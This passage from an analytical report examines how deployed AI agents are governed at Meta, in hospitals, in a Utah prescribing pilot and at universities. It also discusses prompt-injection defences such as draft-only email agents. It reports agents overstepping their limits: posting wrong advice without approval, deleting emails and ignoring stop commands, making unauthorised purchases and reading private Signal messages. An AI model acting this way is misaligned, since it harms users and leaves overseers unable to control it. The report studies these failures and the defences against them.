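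Willison distrusts filters said to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. The best evidence against him is a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm and published in August 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automated check on their actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The result weakens the case that only removing a capability can work, but the test used 72 scenarios and covered programming, not office email.

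The trifecta fits what happened to Jarvis, which held private emails, took requests from strangers and could reply to them. It doesn't cover Ash's reset or the files that Ash wiped for an impostor, because that damage required only write access and no data had to leave the system. Removing an agent's ability to communicate protects private information but doesn't stop the agent from altering or deleting records.

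### Letting an agent draft but not send

The obvious capability to remove from an email agent is sending. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) describes a setup used by someone he had spoken to. The agent can read the mailbox but cannot change it or connect to the internet. It writes proposed replies in a file for a person to review. The file is plain text because a formatted document could hide instructions from the reviewer. An agent restricted this way helps with drafting but does not act for the institution.

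The restriction has to cover every outward channel. Jarvis disclosed its owner's emails through chat, and an agent at Meta posted an unapproved answer on a company forum, so banning only outgoing email would have stopped neither. The restriction also has to be built into the agent's permissions, not just its instructions. Ash, for example, said it would reply only by email while it was posting on Discord.

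Fowler acknowledges that some risk remains. A hidden instruction can still distort a draft, and the reviewer may not notice. Anthropic's August publication also reported a test in which 1,053 paid software developers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous request during a session. Only 13.6% refused. The automated check would have blocked 89%. Approving commands is different from reviewing letters, but the result gives little reason to trust a clerk to notice distortions while reviewing three hundred drafts a day.

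Fowler calls the arrangement far less capable than an agent with full access to email. Someone has to open and send every reply, and the agent cannot confirm a meeting while its user is away. OpenAI made a similar trade-off in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing connections. OpenAI's security chief said the setting was not meant for everyone.

Fo holds back only messages that the user does not seem to have authorised. Its guardrails raised the share of trap runs without a violation from 88% to 94%, and it still completed about as many errands. However, it asked the user more questions. On control tasks, where the user's answer was always yes, Fo needed 0.42 replies per run, compared with 0.16 for Claude Opus 5.5 with only basic instructions. Most of that difference came from the rest of Fo's software rather than the guardrails. Olieslagers and colleagues used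 a simulated user who always answered according to a fixed intention and never approved anything by reflex, so the benefit in a real office could well be smaller.

An organisation can also divide the work by type of message. A university registry could let its agent send acknowledgements in fixed wording, which contain no private data, but have it save any reply that mentions a student's record as a draft.

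## Meta: an agent's unapproved answer on a company forum

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta answered a technical question on an internal forum without anyone's approval. The answer was wrong. An employee followed it, and for nearly two hours engineers could open company and user data they were not authorised to see.

The agent was doing ordinary office work, and the reports mention no attacker. The news site The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a question, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Jarvis, to analyse it. The agent did so, then posted its advice under the question without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who had asked the question acted on the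 advice. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

### A rogue agent or a human error

Several headlines called the agent "rogue", including The Information's headline and Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor, also uses the word and wrongly calls the tool "Meta's OpenClaw". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) more carefully attaches "reportedly" or "allegedly" to each step.

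Meta emphasized the human's role in the incident. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton, who told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Clayton added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. By Meta's account, the engineer who made the change could have prevented the exposure by knowing better or by checking. Meta also said that no user data was mishandled. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Outsiders can't verify this because it depends on Meta's access logs.

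The two versions hardly differ on the sequence of events. "Rogue" is misleading because it suggests that the agent opened the data itself or defied an order. The agent did not open the data, and the reports say it posted without approval, not that it had been told not to post. The Verge found it unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer at all. One Slashdot reader remarked that if an employee had posted the same bad advice, people would blame weak controls rather than say the employee had gone rogue.

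But Meta's version also leaves out that posting on a forum is an action, since it changes a system that other people read. The post was the only step in the sequence that no person had chosen.

### Who could have prevented it

| Who | Part in the exposure | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who invoked the agent | Gave the task to an agent that was able to post | That it could post, if the tool made this clear |
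| The agent | Generated wrong advice and published it | Only what its instructions and the request contained, which may not have covered who should see the answer |
| The employee who acted | Made the change | That a bot wrote the answer, but perhaps not that no colleague had checked it |
| The tool's designers | Let the agent post without an approval step | That similar agents had acted without asking |
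| The people who run the access system | Let the change expose data to unauthorised staff | Which data were sensitive and who was entitled to see them |

Meta's criticism of the employee who acted on the advice is partly fair. That person had the last chance to stop the mistake and knew that a bot had written the advice. However, people ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong one. The engineer who used the agent may have been a better judge. If the agent had returned its analysis privately, the engineer could have read it, tested it or discarded it. Instead, the agent posted it directly and skipped the only review the arrangement seemed to provide.

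The designers had a recent warning. In February Summer Yue, who leads safety work in Meta's AI division, said publicly that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It also ignored her commands to stop. Meta may have had only a few weeks to learn from this, but the incident showed fairly plainly that the software itself has to withhold a post until somebody approves it.

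Clayton told The Verge that the agent worked "within a secure development environment". Such an environment can keep an agent away from live systems, but this agent could still affect them through people who had access. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Least privilege would still have helped if Meta had applied it to the forum by letting the agent read questions but not answer them.

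The access system is harder to judge because Clayton's statement did not explain what the engineer changed. An employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident worse, according to Privacy Guides. If one person's mistake could open sensitive data to many colleagues, a rule requiring a second person to approve such changes might have prevented the exposure. The same rule would also help protect against bad advice from a human. Meta had another internal exposure in June, when anyone in the company could access data from a programme that records employees' keystrokes and screens, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The two incidents may have had different causes, but the second gives some reason to doubt that one careless engineer explains the first.

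All five parties belong to Meta, which supplied the agent, ran the forum and controlled access to the data. The Ontario hospital, by contrast, had to deal with an outside company and a physician it no longer employed. Meta must answer to the users whose data was exposed however it divides the blame internally, though that division affects what it repairs.

### How posting changes a draft

If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the answer would have been a draft. The engineer knew what the request had been and that nobody had checked the result, and could have ignored it. Instead, the agent posted the answer directly under the question on a forum where colleagues give advice. Readers could not see the engineer's request, and they might reasonably have assumed that an engineer who used an agent to answer a colleague had read the answer before it appeared.

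The disclaimer did not correct that assumption, because it only identified the author as a bot. A reader deciding whether to follow the advice also needs to know whether anyone has reviewed it. A label stating that no employee had checked the answer would have been more useful.

Whether the agent spoke in Meta's name is debatable. An answer on an internal forum has roughly the authority of a colleague's advice, less than an official instruction, so the agent only loosely fits the definition of an institutional actor. It fits better than the Ontario note-taker did, because its answer led an employee to change the company's systems. When an agent makes statements to customers, the question becomes a legal one, as it did with Air Canada's chatbot.

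There is little evidence on how much employees rely on such answers. The Meta case shows that a labelled answer can mislead someone, but not how often this happens, since nobody files an incident report when a colleague tests bad advice and discards it. Kairinos's view is an opinion from someone who sells AI safety services. The surveys that ITPro cites beside it don't measure whether employees believe what agents write. In one, by the identity security company SailPoint, 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed systems without authorisation. The closest evidence is probably Anthropic's test, in which most of the paid developers failed to refuse a dangerous request, though someone reading a forum has more time to think.

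Meta's plans depend on employees doing better than they did in this case. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, says he expects agents to do most of the work in future, while employees direct them and check the results. In March, the agent published its answer before the engineer could review it.

### Muse and the private messages

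In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the public that can answer email, book appointments and buy things. It includes the kind of check that the forum agent lacked. When Muse proposes an action, a separate component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives shared NIST's worry that users would approve requests by reflex, so Muse is supposed to ask only about more sensitive actions.

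Meta's employees also used Muse, and by November many had complained about it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* draws on more than two dozen internal posts about things the agent did without being asked. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had enrolled his dog in an insurance plan at $888 a month instead of $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. If these reports are right, Sentinel either failed to treat the purchases as sensitive or relied on authorisation the employees did not think they had given.

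One employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had surprised him in a similar way, and that he had found it had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Notifications can contain the text of incoming messages.

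Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with accessibility tools, which Apple provides for people with disabilities. In both cases it used permissions from its initial set-up rather than the connector through which users normally link an app. The iPhone blocked the same requests. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that Muse did not break Signal's encryption, because the messages were already readable on the device. The tests confirm that Muse could get the messages this way, but they do not confirm the whole complaint, because the testers told Muse to read the messages and the employee had not.

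Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. He and the employee could both be right, because she may have accepted a request for notification access during set-up without realising that it covered her sister's messages. The Ontario physician's calendar permission had much the same flaw.

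Other employees received messages that seemed to belong to someone else. During a chat about fishing conditions, Muse gave one of them the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Roberts said that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made the information up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. It found reports of similar messages from mid-September into November, although a member of the Muse team had described one in late September as a temporary glitch, fixed the same day. The employee who received the balances could not tell whether Muse had invented them or was leaking customers' data.

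Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public, UA.News reports. The internal posts therefore can't show how often customers have these problems, but at least one customer has had a similar one. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. The agent agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's home address and arranged a collection without the seller realising that anyone was coming. The buyer took the message as the seller's own invitation. It isn't clear whether Muse exceeded its permissions or used an approval the seller had already given.

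Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what Muse does. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues against this kind of arrangement. He says a company that releases an agent should be responsible for the harm it causes, as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite. The comparison is imperfect because either the company that designed Muse or the user who set it to work could be seen as its owner. Still, a Meta employee did not know she had given Muse access to Signal, and it is hard to hold a user responsible for that.

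Other companies have begun to close the routes Muse used. Signal now blocks screenshots of its app, though its president, Meredith Whittaker, warned that an agent might still find messages in a device's files. In November, Apple separated accessibility access from broader control of a Mac in a test version of its operating system, but it kept the permissions people had already granted.

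## Hospitals: from writing notes to orders, billing and prescriptions

A hospital can buy an AI agent from the supplier of its electronic health record, the software in which clinicians read charts, write notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. Epic, the largest US supplier, has 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). During 2026 Epic and its rival Oracle extended their AI products from writing text towards ordering, billing and planning visits. These products already work inside the patient's record, so the main limit on them is which actions a clinician still has to confirm.

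### From draft notes to orders

Epic's Chart with Art records the conversation between patient and clinician, drafts a note and prepares other paperwork for the clinician to review. Epic counted more than 70 specialties using it by August 2026, and nurses were using it at the bedside in 11 health systems. Oracle's Clinical AI Agent also transcribes dictated notes. Clinicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and signing the result, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*.

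Both companies also offer chart review, in which the software summarises a patient's record. More than 300 health systems use Epic's summaries. In a survey by Epic, 68% of users said that summaries drawing on other organisations' notes had highlighted information they would not otherwise have found. However, users are unlikely to know what a summary left out. Summaries also have no line for a clinician to sign, and a clinician can check one only by opening the documents behind it, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

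Orders go a step beyond notes because other people carry them out on the patient. Chart with Art has queued orders as well as drafted notes since its launch in February, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, and Oracle added automated order creation to its agent earlier in the year. A queued order for a blood test has no effect until a clinician signs it, but the clinician now decides whether to reject a test already on the screen instead of choosing one.

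Some products already act on what they find in patient records. Jackie Gerhart, Epic's chief medical officer, described a tool that reads chest X-ray reports. If a report recommends a follow-up, the tool can enter the finding in the patient's record and schedule the appointment. Her description did not mention anyone approving the booking. Epic also credits its AI with a 69% early detection rate for lung cancer at a Cincinnati hospital, against a national average of 46%. That comparison doesn't isolate the AI's effect, since the hospital's rate may have been above average before it had the tool.

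At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Utah, agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health systems scale AI agents*, February 2026). If nobody approves each change, these agents meet the definition of an institutional actor, while the note-taker does not, although it is technically more impressive. Executives told Becker's that most of their agents did administrative work. Mass General Brigham, a large Massachusetts system, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) argues that the boundary between administrative and clinical action is not a firm one, because a scheduling agent can delay a scan that a doctor wanted urgently.

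### Epic's plans for routine visits

In August 2026 Epic introduced Ergo Visit, which combines several of its products around one appointment. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) reports that before the visit, Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, and Art, its assistant for clinicians, compile a list of topics for the physician. During the visit the physician can ask Art questions and look up how doctors treated similar patients elsewhere. The physician still sees the patient and chooses the treatment. When Ergo Visit was introduced, it was in use at one health system, Ochsner Health, and by five physicians in Garden Plot, Epic's programme for smaller independent practices.

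By October Epic was exploring agents for routine visits to reduce appointment delays, according to *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026). The company had linked agents to the shortage of primary care doctors the year before. In Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS25* (2025), Epic executive Seth Howard said that agents would do more of the work leading up to a visit. An agent that handled the visit itself would take on much more. A clinician might still sign at the end, but would be reviewing the agent's account rather than assessing the patient directly.

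Epic has a fair record of delivering what it announces, though slowly. Its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers in August that of the 167 projects the company had tracked since the previous year's meeting, it had finished 84 on time and 76 were still in progress. Exploring an idea is also a weaker commitment than setting a date for a project.

Agent Factory, which lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code, has early users and should be widely available in 2027. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes the resulting agents as autonomous agents in clinical workflows. ECU Health's agent summarises requests to transfer patients, which Epic estimates saves 20 hours a week. This is useful, but the agent is at the same stage as a tool that summarises charts.

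The agents' reach is growing faster than the examples suggest. In October Epic launched Connectors, which let its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). It also plans to let outside agents into its own software in 2027. An Epic manager announced this at a November conference but did not specify which clinical or administrative functions those agents could use (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Howard said at the conference that patients and health systems should decide which applications connect. Each hospital would then have to decide what an outside agent may do to its records.

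### Billing codes and payments

Insurers use billing codes to identify what a doctor did and decide how much to pay. Oracle's agent analyses the conversation during a visit and suggests codes, which the clinician can review and confirm before submitting them. A wrong code can bill for work that nobody did, so this confirmation matters legally as well as clerically. Epic wants to remove some of it by having future versions of Penny, its billing assistant, complete coding and appeals against insurers' refusals independently. Epic reports that one health system prepared drug approval requests to insurers 42% faster with the current version.

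Athelas, a company that sells software to clinics, went further in August 2026 with a product called Practice Manager. It runs three functions with limited human input, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Athelas Claims a First in Agentic Practice Management* (2026). One checks claims for errors against rules that staff write in plain English. Another drafts corrections to claims that insurers have refused. The third posts payments by tracing the clinic's bank deposits to the insurer's line-by-line statement of what it paid and declined, then recording the result.

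An agent that posts payments records money that has already arrived. It has less power than the agent that ran Anthropic's shop, which could spend money, but a posting error could still lead a clinic to bill a patient for something the insurer had paid. Like the payroll program that made the definition of an institutional actor look too broad, the posting agent has standing access and changes financial records, but may need very little judgement to match deposits to statements. Refused claims need more judgement, and vendors are more cautious with them. Athelas and its competitors Waystar and Athenahealth do not describe any agent that closes a refused claim before a person has approved the correction.

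Athelas reports that one physical therapy group cut its billing costs by 75% and an orthopaedic group cut its pending work items by 81.5% in a week. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and no peer-reviewed study has measured how agent-run billing affects the accuracy of claims. Athelas's parent company, Commure, publishes the contract that makes it answerable for patient data, but the contract does not mention AI or automated processing. Neither the contract nor Athelas's published material explains who oversees claims that an agent submits without human review. An insurer with questions about such a claim would probably contact the clinic first, since the claim is for the clinic's services.

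| Task | Status in late 2026 | What a person still confirms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes | Released by Epic and Oracle | The clinician edits and signs the note | A randomised trial of two other products, with mixed results |
| Summarising charts | Released by both | Nothing, unless the clinician opens the sources | Epic's survey of users |
| Preparing orders | Released by both | The clinician signs the order | Vendors' descriptions |
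| Suggesting billing codes | Released by Oracle | The clinician confirms the codes | Oracle's claims |
| Posting payments | Released by Athelas | Little, by Athelas's account | Unaudited customer figures |
| Completing codes and appeals alone | Planned by Epic | Possibly nothing | None yet |
| Handling routine visits | Epic is exploring it | Depends on a design Epic has not settled | None yet |

The same distinction between plans and products applies to Oracle. Its web page for health agents promotes automated scheduling in the present tense, but states that the product "is planned to" organise appointments and manage waiting lists.

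### Whether a signature shows that anyone checked

Most of the released products depend on a clinician's signature. The best evidence on what happens before a clinician signs comes from note-taking. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two note-takers, Nabla or DAX, or to work as usual. Nabla's users spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group, and DAX's users showed no significant change. Users of both products reported, on a five-point scale, that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

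That is a smaller gain than most vendors advertise, and the finding on errors matters more for oversight. Physicians were reading the drafts closely enough to find serious mistakes, but their reports cover only the mistakes they noticed. Judging by what Ontario's auditor general found, the drafts contain many that physicians could miss. Careful checking also uses up the time the product saves, so a clinician who saves a lot of time may be reading less.

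Message volume makes this harder. Snider (2026), a presentation on nursing informatics, gives figures for a health system that was among the first to use Epic's AI-drafted replies to patients. Requests for medical advice rose 55% between the December 2023 and December 2025 counts, from 172,530 to 268,087. The average time to complete a request fell from 6.55 days to 2.54. The share completed within 24 hours rose from 85% to almost 88%, then fell to about 80%. The AI drafts may have helped staff keep up, but the health system also changed how it sorted messages and renewed prescriptions. All of these figures measure volume or speed, so they don't show whether nurses checked the drafts or sent wrong ones unread.

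Suppose a nurse has two hours a day for 60 drafted replies, or two minutes each. If the volume rises by 55% and the time stays the same, the nurse has about 77 seconds for each of 93 replies. That might be enough for a question about opening hours, but probably not for one that requires looking through the patient's medications.

A hospital could count how often clinicians change a draft, but that number is hard to interpret on its own. Few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them, and many could mean that doctors dislike the style. A better test is to put known errors into practice drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's test of software developers worked roughly this way, and most of the developers failed. Doctors may do better because they are professionally trained and have a patient in mind, but a hospital that has not run such a test has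 little basis for assuming so.

The signature still identifies someone who must explain the note and can face sanctions for it, but patients may take it as proof of a careful review. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) cites polling that suggests more adults accept AI in health care if a human makes the final check. It also describes a new California law that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Such a law could protect a doctor who disagrees with a draft, but the doctor first needs time to read it.

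### Agents under a clinician's login

Some hospitals also let agents act through the clinician's own account. On 15 September 2026, Imprivata, which specialises in login and access systems, published a survey in which the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 US leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy in health organisations. Twenty-eight percent of the organisations had agents in production, and another 44% were piloting them.

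The most widely repeated figure is that 72% of these leaders said people deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* that this does not mean 72% of deployments lack approval, and the question covers simple tools as well as agents. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, and Tsipursky repeat the figure without "at least occasionally", which makes it sound much worse. The 72% could include a leader whose organisation has one department that once installed an unapproved chatbot.

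Imprivata has an interest in the result, because it sells a product called Agentic Identity Management that controls what agents may do in hospital systems, and its report ends with a pitch for its products. The methodology page leaves out when the survey took place, how Vanson Bourne recruited people, how many declined, whether it weighted the answers and what the questionnaire asked. These omissions matter for at least one result. The rate of unapproved deployment was 73% where a chief AI officer oversees AI strategy, 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. These rates fit the overall rate of 72% only if nearly all the organisations have a chief AI officer in that role, if other arrangements have very high rates, or if the questions differed. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without the questionnaire.

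The survey also found that 35% of organisations run agents in clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% use a mixture of delegated identity and service accounts, and 16% use service accounts alone. About four in five therefore use delegated identity at least in part. The percentages do not show how many hospitals give an agent a doctor's password, which makes the two indistinguishable, and how many have systems that log both the doctor and the agent.

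This matters because the next doctor relies on the medical record to decide treatment, an insurer uses it to check a claim, and a court may use it to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Tsipursky explains that US health privacy law requires hospitals to be able to examine activity in systems that hold patient data, and that federal audit guidance emphasises a unique identifier for each user. The guidance already accounts for access by software as well as people.

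An agent using a doctor's password could open a patient's allergy list at 14:02 and queue an antibiotic at 14:03. If the doctor signs the order at 14:05, along with several others, and the patient has a severe reaction, the log will appear to show that she read the allergy list and ignored it. A doctor who never saw the list could not prove that the agent opened it, and a careless doctor who did read it could blame the agent. Security specialists use the term non-repudiation for the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it later. A shared login removes that assurance for the doctor's actions as well as the agent's.

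Patient privacy also becomes harder to protect. Hospitals check access logs for staff who open the charts of neighbours or celebrities. If an agent opens hundreds of charts a day under a nurse's name, it would be difficult to find one that she opened improperly herself.

Giving agents their own identities would fix much of this. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata executive, told Bettelheim that hospitals should give an agent credentials for one task and a set time. His company works in that market, but the advice also follows the standard security principle of least privilege. Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy, proposes an "authority map" that names each agent's human owner and lists the systems it may use, the actions it may take alone and those that need approval. Direct connections could make this easier, but at the November conference the interoperability specialist Brendan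 Keeler said that software operating a screen can sometimes do more of a task than a direct connection allows. As long as that is true, developers have a reason to build agents that work through clinicians' screens, where borrowing a clinician's login is the obvious shortcut.

### The American Medical Association's four questions

On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, released a voluntary framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, summarising it for the National Law Review, quotes its central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework organises the decision about an agent's authority around four topics.

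The first is function: what the agent does, for which patients and in what setting. An agent that documents visits needs different treatment from one that diagnoses, even if a hospital buys both as a single product. Evidence and risk come next, so the clinician should ask what shows that the agent can perform this function and what happens if it fails. The review should be stricter where failure would do more harm. Authority and oversight come only after that, and cover what the agent may do and who supervises it. The AMA wants providers to revisit evidence and authority regularly, so an agent could lose permissions as well as gain them.

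The framework's last topic is accountability, which it assigns according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The nurse with 93 drafted replies can reject any of them, but the hospital sets her workload and chose the software, and the vendor may know more about the software's error rate than she or the hospital does. Although a signature puts most of the responsibility on the person who signs, the AMA's criteria would spread it to those who made careful review impractical.

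The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it leaves that judgement largely to organisations that may want the savings. The AMA added some detail in June, when it adopted a separate policy calling for AI decision tools to give physicians information they can understand and evaluate. In November its delegates voted to seek legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The AMA presents its position on liability as a protection for patients, but it would also protect the association's members. That doesn't make it wrong, since a doctor usually can't inspect the product for defects.

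### Utah's acne prescriptions

Eight days before the AMA released its framework, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved the pilot through a program for testing AI under supervision. The system treats mild and moderate acne in telehealth consultations, and the office's director, Zach Boyd, called the condition comparatively low risk in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

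The list applies the principle of least privilege to prescribing. A regulator can examine every drug this system can prescribe, whereas an email agent can write almost anything to almost anyone. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. That list is much longer, but a doctor had already chosen each drug for the patient, while Nolla's system makes the first choice of drug.

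The system's authority grows in stages. For the first 100 patients, it drafts prescriptions and a physician approves each one before it goes out. From patient 101 to patient 500, the system prescribes and a physician reviews the decision afterwards. It is then an institutional actor rather than a drafting aid, though the software itself may not have changed. The physician can still correct a treatment or raise an alarm, but the patient may already have used the drug. After the 500th patient, a physician checks a weekly sample of prescriptions, and doctors look at the others only if something prompts them to.

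The early stages provide real but limited evidence. If a physician finds no serious error in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would produce 100 clean cases in a row roughly one time in 20. After 500 clean cases, the rate could still be about 0.6%. Both calculations assume that every error is visible when the physician reviews the decision and that the physician notices it. However, irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work may become apparent only weeks later.

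A weekly sample is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If one prescription in 200 is wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the chance of seeing at least one error is about 10% in a given week and 63% over ten weeks. The sample would reveal a sudden deterioration much sooner, which is probably its main value. To detect rare harm, the pilot needs patients to report problems and someone to connect the reports.

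The reported thresholds are also based on the number of patients rather than on results. Under the AMA's principle, the system would have to perform well to move past the 100-patient threshold and keep performing well after the 500th patient. Utah may apply such a condition, and its wider programme includes outside evaluators, but if only the number of patients counted, a mediocre system would pass both thresholds just as a good one would. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, too recently to show much about patients' outcomes.

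Criticism of Utah's approach began with the earlier renewal programme, when members of the state's medical licensing board objected that the office had not asked for their input before the programme started. Boyd has since said that the office is bringing in more stakeholders and expertise. University of Utah Health and Intermountain have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings. Jim Hotaling, the university system's chief innovation officer, said such tools could improve care with critical evaluation and "a human in the loop", a description that fits the first stage of the Nolla pilot much better than the last.

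The licensing board's objection also concerns who is accountable for a bad prescription. A board can suspend the licence of a doctor who prescribes carelessly, but it has no equivalent power over software. A physician who checks a weekly sample has no chance to stop a prescription outside it. By the AMA's criteria, most of the accountability for that prescription would fall on Nolla, which designed the system, and some on the state that let it prescribe. One proposed answer is to license the AI itself. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March asked the association to draft model legislation to prevent the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". A licence would give the board something to revoke, but the patient would still need a person or a company to correct the treatment.

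## Universities: whether to govern agents as staff or as software

Licensing an AI system would bring it under rules written for doctors. Universities are having a similar argument about agents in their own offices. In 2026 Cole Camplese, chief information officer of the University of Texas at Austin, asked whether an agent that does a full-time employee's work should be governed like an employee. In September of that year Shane Callahan, his counterpart at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, said universities could use their existing processes for new technology.

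### A position description for an agent

In UT Austin's *Do Our Agents Need Identities?*, Camplese contrasts the university's agents with its employees. Every employee has an Enterprise ID, which links them to their system access, a budget and a place in the organisation chart, and the university's personnel software, Workday, tracks them from hiring to retirement. Agents have no such record, and Camplese writes that they "float in a governance gap".

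Camplese suggests a UT Agent Registry, though he phrases it as a question. The university would record what each agent does, which systems it uses, what authority it has, who supervises it, and how its performance is measured and audited. Each agent would also have a position description and a reporting line. Camplese also mentions a professional development budget, which for software would probably have to mean money for testing and updates.

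The best argument for copying personnel rules is that they continue to operate after the hiring decision. When a manager leaves, someone has to take over that manager's staff, who at the very least need their holidays approved. An agent has no such need to alert anyone that its owner is gone, so it can keep running for years, much as the Ontario physician's calendar invitation outlasted his job.

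Camplese also wants the university to account for agents' work when it plans staffing. He asks whether the staffing model should include an agent that does procurement reviews that would otherwise take two full-time employees, and whether the university needs a separate count of agents when it reports headcount to its governing board. If an office leaves two posts empty because it has an agent, and the vendor then withdraws the product, such a count would help the university see that nobody is left to do the work.

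Camplese's report to the wider UT System covers the campus's AI tools and the types of work they do, but in less detail than his registry. Workday (2026) describes a register in which agents act either as themselves or with a worker's permissions, so the university may not need to build the software, but keeping the entries complete would be harder. In UT Austin's *Organizational AI Enablement*, Camplese plans to pair his teams with offices across campus in "agentic pods", and in another post he imagines a procurement officer building a working application in an afternoon. A registry becomes more useful as more people can create agents, but it also becomes more likely to miss some.

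### The process a university already has

In *Vanderbilt extends university identity governance to AI agents*, Gayton (2026) reports Callahan's view that AI is "another technology tool" and that universities "don't have to recreate everything". Callahan would use the existing governance process and technology intake, the review a department goes through before it adopts new software. He was speaking at a conference held by Okta, which supplies Vanderbilt's sign-on system and has an interest in universities treating agents as an identity problem, but his argument doesn't depend on Okta's products.

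A university's reviewers already know how to check what data a product reads and what its contract allows. A separate registry run by the personnel office would add a second queue, and staff who face two forms may skip both, which is one way shadow AI begins. Vanderbilt's identity system has to handle a person who is a student, an employee and a donor at once, with different access for each role. An agent with one narrow job might be easier to manage. Classing the agent as software also makes it harder for a department to blame it as if it were a careless colleague.

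This view is consistent with Vanderbilt University's *Academic Affairs Guidance for Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools* (2023), which applies existing laws and policies to AI "as with all other tools". Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) takes a similar approach and requires staff to submit a proposed AI tool through a central form before using it for work. Agents fall under the same automation standards as robotic process automation, older software that repeats fixed steps on a screen.

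Callahan conceded that this does not settle who is liable. He asked whether the university or the tool is accountable when an agent exceeds its limits, and whether cyber insurance would help if the agent harmed another company. "We don't understand where liability or responsibility falls at this point," he said. This uncertainty is a problem for the intake approach because reviewers approve a product before anyone knows what it will get wrong.

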